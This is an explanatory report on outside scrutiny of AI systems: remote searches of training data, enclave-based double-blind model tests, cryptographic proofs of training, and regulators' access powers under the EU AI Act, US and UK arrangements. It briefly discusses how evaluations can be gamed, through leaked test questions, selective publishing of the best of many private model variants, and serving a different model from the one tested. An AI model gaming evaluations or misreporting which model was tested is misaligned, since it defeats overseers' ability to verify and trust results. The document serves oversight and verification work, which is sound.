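| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Returned documents that were relevant (precision) | Relevant documents that were returned (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
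| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

These figures imply that the search for "influenza" returned about 60 documents, of which about 13 were relevant, and missed about ten other relevant ones. EleutherAI thinks the search for "subtilis" did better because people write that word in fewer ways. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents.

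EleutherAI says it wanted only a yes-or-no answer, which the search could give fairly reliably if there were several relevant documents and its misses were independent. If a search finds each relevant document with probability r, and misses are independent, it misses all k of them with probability (1 − r)^k. With r at 57%, it would miss a single document 43% of the time, but all of five documents only about 1.5% of the time. With keywords, though, misses often aren't independent. If every dangerous document in a dataset uses a strain's code name and never the word "influenza", the search will miss them all.

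In a real examination, nobody would know beforehand which documents the search should find, so nobody could calculate its recall. EleutherAI therefore recommends that evaluators measure how well a search works before they send it. The trial was also very small by industry standards, and the host wanted it to succeed.

OpenMined had already used its software to study social media companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project with the French video platform Dailymotion, which ran alongside similar ones with Twitter and LinkedIn. The project came out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, companies and campaigners formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand.

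Dailymotion used a secure server to hold records of how strongly its algorithm had recommended each video. Outside researchers asked whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their program using mock data and explained it to the company, which approved the program and let it run. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

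Because the researchers never saw the records, Dailymotion could skip the long legal review that direct access usually requires. That is an advantage over the New York case, in which the two sides exchanged hundreds of emails and calls about the inspection. But Dailymotion chose the records and could have refused the question, and the answer was favorable to the company. The result may well be right, but the researchers could not independently check whether the records were complete. Beers and Toner point out that in every use of OpenMined's system so far, the owner has had the right to reject any question.

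### A person in a room or a program from outside

An inspector reading the data in a room can notice things nobody thought to ask about. While looking for newspaper articles, she might see a folder named after a pirate library, open a file and find novels. If a search returns too little, she can read some of the results, see that the documents use a different spelling, and search again within minutes. The evaluator in the EleutherAI trial saw only a summary, so it would have had to guess the spelling and submit another program for approval. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could release a few sample documents to help with this.

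The advantage of inspecting data in person shrinks as the data grows. In one case, Google opened 19 datasets to inspectors, totalling more than 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 million gigabytes. Nobody can read more than a small fraction of that, so an inspector in the room also depends on search programs and can miss the same documents as a remote evaluator.

Approved programs protect the data better, because the evaluator never sees anyone's private writing. They are also easier to repeat, which would suit a regulator that wanted to run the same check on every new dataset. The two methods would work well in sequence. Inspectors could spend a few weeks in the room learning how the developer names and stores its files, then write better programs to send in later.

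With either method, the host can still learn what the examiner is looking for, although Beers and Toner say OpenMined is working on a way for researchers to keep their code private.

### Is it the right dataset, and is it all there?

An inspection is useful only if it covers the right files. In the New York case, OpenAI offered the data "that it locates after a reasonable search", and the protocol allowed OpenAI to add more if it found any. The inspectors therefore relied on OpenAI to find the data they would search.

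Such a gap came to light in the Google case. According to the two sides' joint statement to the court in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the plaintiffs had chosen which datasets to inspect by reading "data cards", Google's descriptions of its datasets. In September 2025 a Google employee testified that the company had also downloaded several large collections of web text, including FineWeb, and made them available to its AI division, Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs concluded that the cards had described only part of the data.

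Google replied that all but one of the collections they were now asking about were missing from the cards because it had never used them to train the models in the case. It added that the employee did not work at DeepMind and had denied knowing anything about what DeepMind trained on.

Much of this argument is about what counts as training data. The plaintiffs include anything that entered Google's development process, even data used only in experiments on how different data affected a model, while Google includes only what it used to train the models themselves. A regulator should settle the definition before an inspection starts, and preferably ask for a list of everything the developer acquired and what it did with each item. Inspectors could then check the list against purchase records, download logs and sworn testimony. The plaintiffs learned of the other collections from testimony,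 not from searching the 19 datasets.

The model itself can provide some evidence. If it reproduces a long passage that appears nowhere in the dataset, and it didn't look the passage up online, then something is probably missing. Membership inference, which privacy checkers use to test whether a model was trained on a record, could also help show that the developer trained on the files in the room. But models reproduce only a small part of what they learn, and membership inference tests are unreliable. If a developer removed awkward pages before the inspection, inspectors might not be able to tell from the model's answers.

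Some of the data may also no longer exist. The News Plaintiffs say that authors suing OpenAI planned a separate motion over its alleged destruction of data related to books. Inspectors without a copy depend on the developer to preserve the data, so a regulator would need the power to order its preservation before announcing an inspection.

A standard program can reduce a dataset of any size to a short string of characters, called a digital fingerprint, that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. If the developer deposited the fingerprint with the regulator when training began, inspectors could recompute it years later to check whether the files were the same. The fingerprint would not prove that the developer had trained the model on those files, or only on those files. Cryptographic proofs of training aim to show both.

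Neither the court protocols nor OpenMined's software provided such a proof. EleutherAI lists confirming that a search ran on the promised data as future work, and Beers and Toner say only that later versions could include checks against deleted records. Inspectors in the lawsuits can at least question the developer's employees under oath, which a regulator relying only on remote searches could not do.

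## Can a model be tested inside hardware that keeps its weights secret?

Examiners can already test a model this way if they bring a fixed set of questions. In 2026 two outside organisations tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models on secret questions without receiving its weights and, as far as anyone knows, without Google seeing the questions. They used a hardware enclave, a part of a processor that hides code and data from whoever operates the computer.

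Half the purpose of such testing is to hide the examiner's questions from the developer. An examiner who sends questions through a developer's ordinary online service reveals them to the developer, and they may end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint report on the Gemini trial, cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it covered. Even an unintended leak inflates the model's score. The developer can promise not to keep logs, but the examiner has no way to check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on outside access has protected the developer and neglected the examiner, which makes the results hard to trust.

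### How an enclave works

Suppose an examiner has 500 secret questions about growing a dangerous virus, and a developer has a model it won't hand over. They rent a machine from a cloud company that neither fully trusts.

An ordinary computer has to decrypt data in memory before processing it, so the cloud company could read both the questions and the weights there. An enclave encrypts its memory too. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the key.

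Encryption does not protect the test questions if the program inside the enclave sends them to the developer, so both sides need to know what software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a digital fingerprint, called a measurement, of the next layer before handing over control. These measurements cover the firmware, the operating system and the program that will run the test.

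The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, a step called attestation. It derives its signing key from secret numbers that its maker burned into it at the factory. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The examiner sends a random number that has to appear in the signed report, so no one can pass off an old report as new.

A large model also needs an AI chip, so the protection has to cover that chip too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches. The AI chip can have its own enclave support, or it can be linked to an enclave on the main processor. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a system of the first kind, in which the server has to prove that it has a genuine AMD processor and a genuine NVIDIA H100 AI chip, both running in confidential mode.

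The examiner can use a matching fingerprint to confirm which version of the software is running, but she also needs to know what that version does. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, she can compile it herself, or ask someone she trusts to do so, and compare the fingerprints. She would check the code for any way to extract data or gain access. An administrator who could log in remotely, for example, could change the program after the check, so enclaves run a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen.

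The two sides release their secrets only when every fingerprint matches. The signed report includes a public key that the enclave has just created, and only that enclave can decrypt what is encrypted with it. The developer encrypts the weights, then uses the enclave's public key to encrypt the key that decrypts them. The examiner does the same with her questions. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients both sides agreed on, and shuts down.

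| | Developer | Examiner | Machine's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can see | Hidden | Hidden |
| Test questions | Hidden | Can see | Hidden |
| Answers and scores | Only if both sides agreed | Only if both sides agreed | Hidden |
| Fingerprints of the software | Can check | Can check | Can check |
| Switching the enclave off | Only if it rented the machine | Only if she rented the machine | Can do |

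A developer's code for running its model can reveal how the model works, and an examiner may want to hide her code for scoring the answers. PySyft, the OpenMined software that EleutherAI used in its training-data trial, lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. A companion tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two sets of numbers, none of which can send data out. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code won't leak her questions, even though she doesn't know what it does.

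### A rehearsal with public material

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Neither organisation used anything secret. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

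A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations read and approved the program, and the enclave then ran it on the GPT-2 model and the five rows.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly 27 minutes preparing and approving a test with five rows. Participants found the technical detail difficult and asked for something like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure site. The trial also left GPT-2's architecture visible to the researcher, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

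### What an enclave costs

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost by testing Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclave service. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising news articles, and avoiding toxic replies.

Nitro enclaves had limited memory and couldn't use an AI chip, so the researchers ran the model on an ordinary processor and compressed its weights to four bits each. The table compares the enclave with the same compressed model outside an enclave, and with a less compressed version on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs large models. A token is a word or part of a word.

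| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor without one, mostly because it required renting a larger machine. It ran only about 10% slower. The ordinary processor cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 as the enclave's cost relative to a graphics processor, but their prices put it at about 48.

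Most of that overhead should disappear on AI chips that support enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expect the total to fall to perhaps five times. Trask and colleagues cite a much smaller loss for the H100, less than 5% of computing speed, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, the chip's maker.

The difference in accuracy could matter more to a regulator than the price. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the fuller version. The researchers attribute the gap to compression and a lower limit on how much text the model could take in. The enclave can certify that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so a regulator that tested only the compressed copy for knowledge of viruses might conclude that the original was safer than it is.

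### The Gemini trial

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and the developer couldn't see the evaluators' questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that previously one side had to hand over its questions or the other its weights. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from Google's 2025 range, on a single H100 GPU with an Intel processor in Google's own cloud.

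Two organisations tested the model. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for auditing AI, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test developed by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons had held these questions in reserve, so no model had processed them before. The questions were designed to elicit help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, as well as hate speech and material on self-harm. The answers left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

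Both tests ran, but Trask and colleagues do not report the scores, the number of questions or the cost. The main result is that a large developer and two outside evaluators trusted an enclave with material they wanted to keep secret, which nobody had done in 2024.

The evaluators still had to trust Google more than enclaves require in theory. Google's code for running Gemini included parts that AVERI could not inspect and that the approved-list tool could not check, because rewriting them with open-source software would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The code handled the questions after decryption. It exchanged data with the test program through a channel that works only within one machine, so it didn't need an internet connection, but AVERI could not read all of the code to confirm that it did nothing else.

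The evaluators also could not fully check the operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated how it builds the software. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody else can compile an identical file from the source. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against the user. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud company has no interest in the outcome. In the Gemini trial, however, Google developed the model being tested, operated the machine and supplied the attestation. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, and it had little reason to cheat in a pilot with a small model. But a regulator investigating Google should not accept the same arrangement.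 The regulator could rent the machine from another company, as was done in the 2024 trial, and verify the chip's signature itself.

Other organisations are taking up the method. In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to do research with OpenMined on testing AI systems while their models, data or test questions stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). IT Brief reports that MLCommons and Google have launched a service for testing medical AI models on hospitals' patient records inside enclaves, which hide the records from the developer and the developer's code from the hospital.

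### What a sealed test can't explore

All three trials sent prepared questions to a model and collected its answers. None tried white-box work, such as reading or changing the model's activations. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators need direct access to the weights to do either. They also say that developers tend to give such access only to people they work with closely, such as their own employees.

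The examiner could still do this work in an enclave. She could write a program that reads the model's activations as the model answers her questions about viruses, then returns only a summary. But she would have to write another program to follow up anything odd, as on OpenSAFELY, and here the developer would have to approve it. At the pace of the 2024 rehearsal, she could get through about 17 programs in an eight-hour day, with staff from both sides on call throughout. Lawyers and engineers reviewing code for a secret model would probably be much slower. Trask and colleagues already consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power.

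The two sides could instead approve a set of research tools once and let the examiner combine them as she liked inside the enclave, with a limit on how much data could leave. She still could not use a tool that nobody had thought to include. The tools would also need careful vetting for calculations that could reveal the weights.

Model size is another obstacle. The H100 in the Gemini trial had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips, all with enclaves and exchanging encrypted data. Trask and colleagues describe using several chips together in this way as the next step. OpenMined warned in its 2024 report that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model, a problem that a single chip doesn't have.

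### Trust in the chip maker

Both sides have to trust the company that made the chip. Intel and AMD keep the lowest layers of their processors' software secret, so outsiders can't compile and check it. The same companies vouch for the signatures on the attestation reports. If a maker mishandled its certification keys, or the secret numbers in its chips leaked, an attacker could pass off a fake enclave as genuine. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same low-level software, so an operator can't use a special version against one victim.

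Researchers with physical access to the machine have also broken the security of some enclaves, so an enclave in a developer's or regulator's building still needs locks and guards that the other side trusts.

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it a significant extra layer of defence. This assessment seems right for examining models. An enclave makes it harder for a curious administrator to copy the weights, but on its own it is a poor defence against a foreign intelligence service that can get into the building.

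Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers. This makes the result more trustworthy, but it also gives an attacker more chances to steal the weights. Suppose each of three makers has an independent 5% chance of having a broken enclave. If the regulator accepts a result only when all three enclaves agree, an attacker can fake it only if all three are broken, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But the attacker can steal the weights if even one is broken, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For a dangerous model, the more trustworthy result doesn't seem worth the added risk of theft.

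### Is the tested model the one in use?

A test in an enclave still doesn't settle whether the developer submitted the same model it sells. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best score.

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to close this gap. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. The developer then serves its customers from an enclave too, which compares the fingerprint of the weights it has received with the one in the record and shuts down if they don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the model with that score produced it. A customer who receives dangerous advice can show the regulator which tested model gave it.

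The developer would have to run its public service in enclaves, which is called confidential inference. Some companies already do this to protect their customers' privacy. The AI company Cohere describes a service of its own in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. The customer's software checks the enclave and refuses to connect if the enclave is running unexpected code. Google Cloud now hosts part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests privately, on Intel and NVIDIA chips with enclaves. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

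Developers also have a security reason to adopt enclaves. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that RAND strongly recommends them for protecting the weights of models that need RAND's two highest levels of security. A regulator might therefore find much of the equipment already in place.

The regulator would still have to settle some details. A developer that uses enclaves for privacy doesn't have to publish the fingerprint of its weights. Every update changes the fingerprint, even if the model's behaviour changes only slightly, so the regulator would need a rule for when to test again. The public service also adds instructions and safety filters to the model, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. If a developer served 1% of its customers from outside an enclave, only those customers would find the signed statement missing.

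### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance without a trusted chip. It lets developers prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. Anyone can check the proof, and faking one would require breaking standard cryptography.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZKAudit, which applies such proofs to training. The developer first publishes fingerprints of its training data, committing itself to that data. During training, it produces proofs that each new set of weights follows from the previous weights and the committed data. Finally, it publishes a fingerprint of the finished weights.

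A regulator can then ask a precise question, such as whether the data contain a certain book, by choosing a function F. The developer computes y = F(D, w) from its secret data D and weights w, and publishes y with a proof that it used the D and w behind the published fingerprints. The inspectors in the copyright lawsuits had no such proof. The regulator learns nothing about the data or weights beyond y.

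The same technique could show which model a developer's public service is using. The developer could attach a proof to an answer, showing that it came from the weights with the published fingerprint. The regulator would compare that fingerprint with the one from the enclave test.

Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one takes much longer. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could audit a simple recommendation system for as little as $10 and an image classifier for $108. Although these models are tiny by current standards, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, and each doubling of the numerical precision roughly doubled the time.

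Proofs are slow partly because the developer has to turn every operation into equations between whole numbers. Take division, which training uses constantly. To prove that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer has to show that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c.

For example, 17 ÷ 5 is 3.4, which rounds to 3. An ordinary chip does this division in one step, but the proof needs the equation 2 × 17 + 5 = 10 × 3 + 9 and separate checks that each number is in the right range. A large language model performs billions of operations for every word it writes.

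Proving which model produced an answer slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. If "several" means three, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. That is too slow to provide a proof for every customer, but a regulator might demand one for a few randomly chosen answers. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs can also work for training the largest models.

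ZKAudit also has limits that faster computers won't remove. It reveals the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. It shows that the model was trained on the committed data, but not that the data are free of material planted to corrupt the model. A developer could also produce a valid proof for one model while secretly training another.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a cheaper check that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Devices on the developer's network would record fingerprints of the data passing through, so the developer couldn't later change its account of what its computers did. Inspectors would pick some of the recorded work at random and repeat it on separate computers with no outside connection. The backup plan is to use zero-knowledge proofs, if they become practical.

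A random sample can be quite small. If a share q of the answers came from a different model, and repeating an answer always exposed the switch, repeating m randomly chosen answers would reveal at least one switched answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. If q were 1%, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of detection. However, the isolated computers need a copy of the weights to repeat the answers, so the regulator and the developer would still have to agree on who runs those computers.

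## What access can regulators demand, and on whose terms?

The European Union can now order an AI developer to let officials examine a model, including its weights, and can set the technical terms of the examination. In the United States and Britain, officials still depend largely on the developer's agreement.

In the EU, the power to demand access belongs to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the information the office has already requested doesn't settle the matter. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger that could affect the Union as a whole, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

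Article 92 allows access through an API, the connection that lets programs send questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, which the Commission added in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). That regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

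### As much access as an employee

The Commission may ask for access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state during use, and to have every level of access the developer gives its own employees. An examiner could therefore do the white-box work that, according to Charnock and colleagues in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried on a model with secret weights.

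The comparison with employees should prevent some arguments, since a developer can hardly call an experiment technically impossible if its own researchers have already run it. But the access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". In a test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus, for example, the developer might accept that the examiner needs to fine-tune the model but deny that she needs its source code.

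Under *Article 101* of the Act, a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing access, but Article 101 sets only one maximum. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

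In urgent cases, the Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and early evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A company about to launch a model would probably fear this more than a fine that might be years away.

The AI Office may struggle to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

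So far, the office is known mainly to have asked AI developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the next step as a test of the rules. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

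### Which power reaches training data?

The regulation's list does not mention training data. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes it, because the staff who build a model can search the data. A developer could reply that the list covers access to the model, which the data is not part of.

*Article 91* offers a safer route. It lets the Commission request the developer's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The contents of the training dataset are surely relevant to whether the developer respected copyright, but it is less clear that "information" includes the whole dataset. The dataset could also be too large to send in practice. The Commission would more likely ask the developer to run searches and report the results. The Commission would then depend on the developer's own searches, as the news publishers suing OpenAI eventually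 did, although the developer could be fined for a false answer.

The Act gives authorities a much clearer right to the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, than to the data behind the most powerful general-purpose models. *Article 74* gives them "full access" to the data a developer used to train and test a high-risk system, including remote access where appropriate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

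The Digital Omnibus also added *Article 75a*, which gives the AI Office powers to inspect certain AI systems. These systems include those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and those that form part of the largest online platforms. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared a draft of these powers to those officials have in competition cases.

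| Power | What it reaches | May officials take copies? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and other information about a general-purpose model | The developer sends the information | Must be necessary for assessing compliance |
| Article 92 and the 2026 regulation | The model, including weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Not stated | Training data not named |
| Article 74 | Training, validation and testing data | Not stated | High-risk systems only |
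| Article 75a | Data and records about certain AI systems | Yes | On-site inspections only within the EU |

### The Commission sets the terms

When the Commission orders access, its decision must specify the technical means, the components it wants to examine, the conditions and the deadline. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed. The party seeking access therefore sets the terms, unlike at a US research data center, where the Census Bureau decides what visitors may do and which software they may use.

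The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. If a developer refused to install the Commission's software or shut down its searches, as the news publishers accused OpenAI of doing, the Commission could fine it for failing to provide access.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must first consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. It must also assess their security arrangements. The experts must promise to maintain those arrangements and keep what they see confidential, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't.

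A developer can object to an expert, but to have the expert removed, it must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This stops developers from excluding the experts they find most troublesome.

The security rule is weaker. The Commission must check whether experts have or can use "information security protocols", but the regulation sets no standard for them. An expert with a locked office and an encrypted laptop might qualify, though that would not protect against a foreign intelligence service. *Article 78* of the Act requires the Commission itself to have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity. Unlike the organisations that process UK government records, which the UK Statistics Authority accredits, the Commission does not need accreditation from an outside body before it receives a developer's secrets.

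### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Research centers, by contrast, record how their data is used. The Census Bureau's server logs what a researcher does, and OpenSAFELY publishes every program that runs on patients' records. These custodians mainly have to guard against the researcher, whereas the Commission also has to keep its questions secret from the developer.

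The logging rule therefore gives the examiner the privacy that Brundage and colleagues wanted for auditors. However, logs also protect the developer and honest examiners. If the weights appeared on a file-sharing site a month after the evaluation and there were no logs, neither the developer nor the examiner could show whether she had taken them. Without logs, the Commission would also have no independent record of its own tests if the developer later accused an expert of inventing a result.

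The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise. The developer could stop recording the examiner's questions and the model's answers but continue to record how many bytes leave the building. It could then detect a sudden transfer of a terabyte without seeing the questions. A full log could also be encrypted, with the key held by someone other than the developer, and opened only after a leak or dispute. The regulation doesn't require either arrangement, but the Commission could include them in its conditions.

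The Commission would also need more than the developer's assurance that logging was off, because the developer runs the machines and an official looking at a terminal can't tell what another computer is recording. Attestation from a hardware enclave could show which software was handling the questions.

### Does access include a copy?

The regulation gives the Commission "access to model weights" but neither requires nor forbids it to take a copy. Access could mean running experiments on the developer's servers or receiving the file. Charnock et al. and Hurel et al. had already used "AL3" in these two different ways.

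A developer that wanted to keep its weights on its own premises could argue that lawmakers meant to leave copying out of Article 92, because Article 75a expressly lets inspectors "take or obtain in any form copies" and Article 92 has no such words. It could also cite Article 78, under which officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary". A copy is hard to justify under that standard if the examiner can do the same test on the developer's premises.

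The Commission could argue that Article 92 allows any "appropriate technical means", and that a copy is necessary when the developer can't be trusted to host the test. Article 78 also requires authorities to secure the data they obtain and delete it once they no longer need it, which makes sense only if they will sometimes hold a developer's material.

The better reading is probably that the Commission may take a copy when nothing less would work, but has to explain why. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

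Elsewhere, the Act does require sensitive material to stay with its holder. When a police, immigration or asylum authority develops certain high-risk systems itself, the technical documentation must remain on its premises. Inspectors with security clearance can see it there immediately on request, or obtain a copy. Lawmakers evidently thought that inspectors needed a right to copy the documentation as well as examine it on site.

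Article 75a may not give the Commission another way to copy a chatbot's weights, even though many chatbots run on their own developer's model. It covers investigations of AI systems, not evaluations of general-purpose models, and its power to enter premises stops at the EU's borders. Officials can also inspect remotely, but it is unclear whether they could download a model from a server in Texas that way.

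### Access to social media data

European law already uses controlled environments for data that companies would prefer to keep private. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give regulators the data needed to check their compliance with the Act. These companies must also give data access to approved researchers who study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content.

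A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and show that she can keep the data secure. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to provide suitable data, and the coordinator decides.

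Under the Commission's detailed 2025 rules, the coordinator also decides how the researcher gets access. If the data is sensitive, the researcher may have to use a controlled environment, which the EU calls a "secure processing environment". The operator must prevent unauthorised copying, limit each researcher to the approved data and log their activity.

This scheme is close to what an AI regulator would need for training data. A public official approves the project, the platform can propose a safer method but can't refuse outright, and the researcher doesn't need her own copy. The platform is also in much the same position as an AI developer, since the research might embarrass it. But the scheme is for researchers who publish their findings, so it doesn't have to keep the subject of the research secret from the platform. An investigator would want to hide her searches from the developer,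 so the logs would have to be kept where the developer couldn't access them.

### Voluntary access in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to check for dangerous hacking abilities. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that the benchmarks for deciding which models the framework covers may be classified.

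Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it shut off the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

HSF Kramer asks how voluntary a review can be when the government can stop the release of a company's product. Developers have good reason to cooperate, but the order, as HSF Kramer and Forrest describe it, doesn't settle whether officials can see the weights, who may watch the tests or what happens to the results. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may also have no formal decision to challenge in court. In Europe, the developer at least receives a written decision with reasons.

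Some American proposals would make access compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy require developers of advanced models to hand over code, training data and weights for testing. This goes further than the EU's rules because the department could demand the material itself. The custody problem would also be at its most serious, since one department could end up holding the weights of every leading American model.

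In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different law that would include compulsory outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. These evaluators wouldn't need to take the weights away, and might learn about unreported tests from colleagues. But evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their views, so it would matter who appointed and paid them and how often they were replaced.

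### A refusal in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested many new models with their developers' permission. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, versions that weren't public, and internal security information. The researchers' findings led the company to change its safeguards. Anthropic provided this access voluntarily, and it seems to have been deeper than what many evaluators get.

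A year later, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The article relies on unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. Neither side has said whether the institute would receive the model later.

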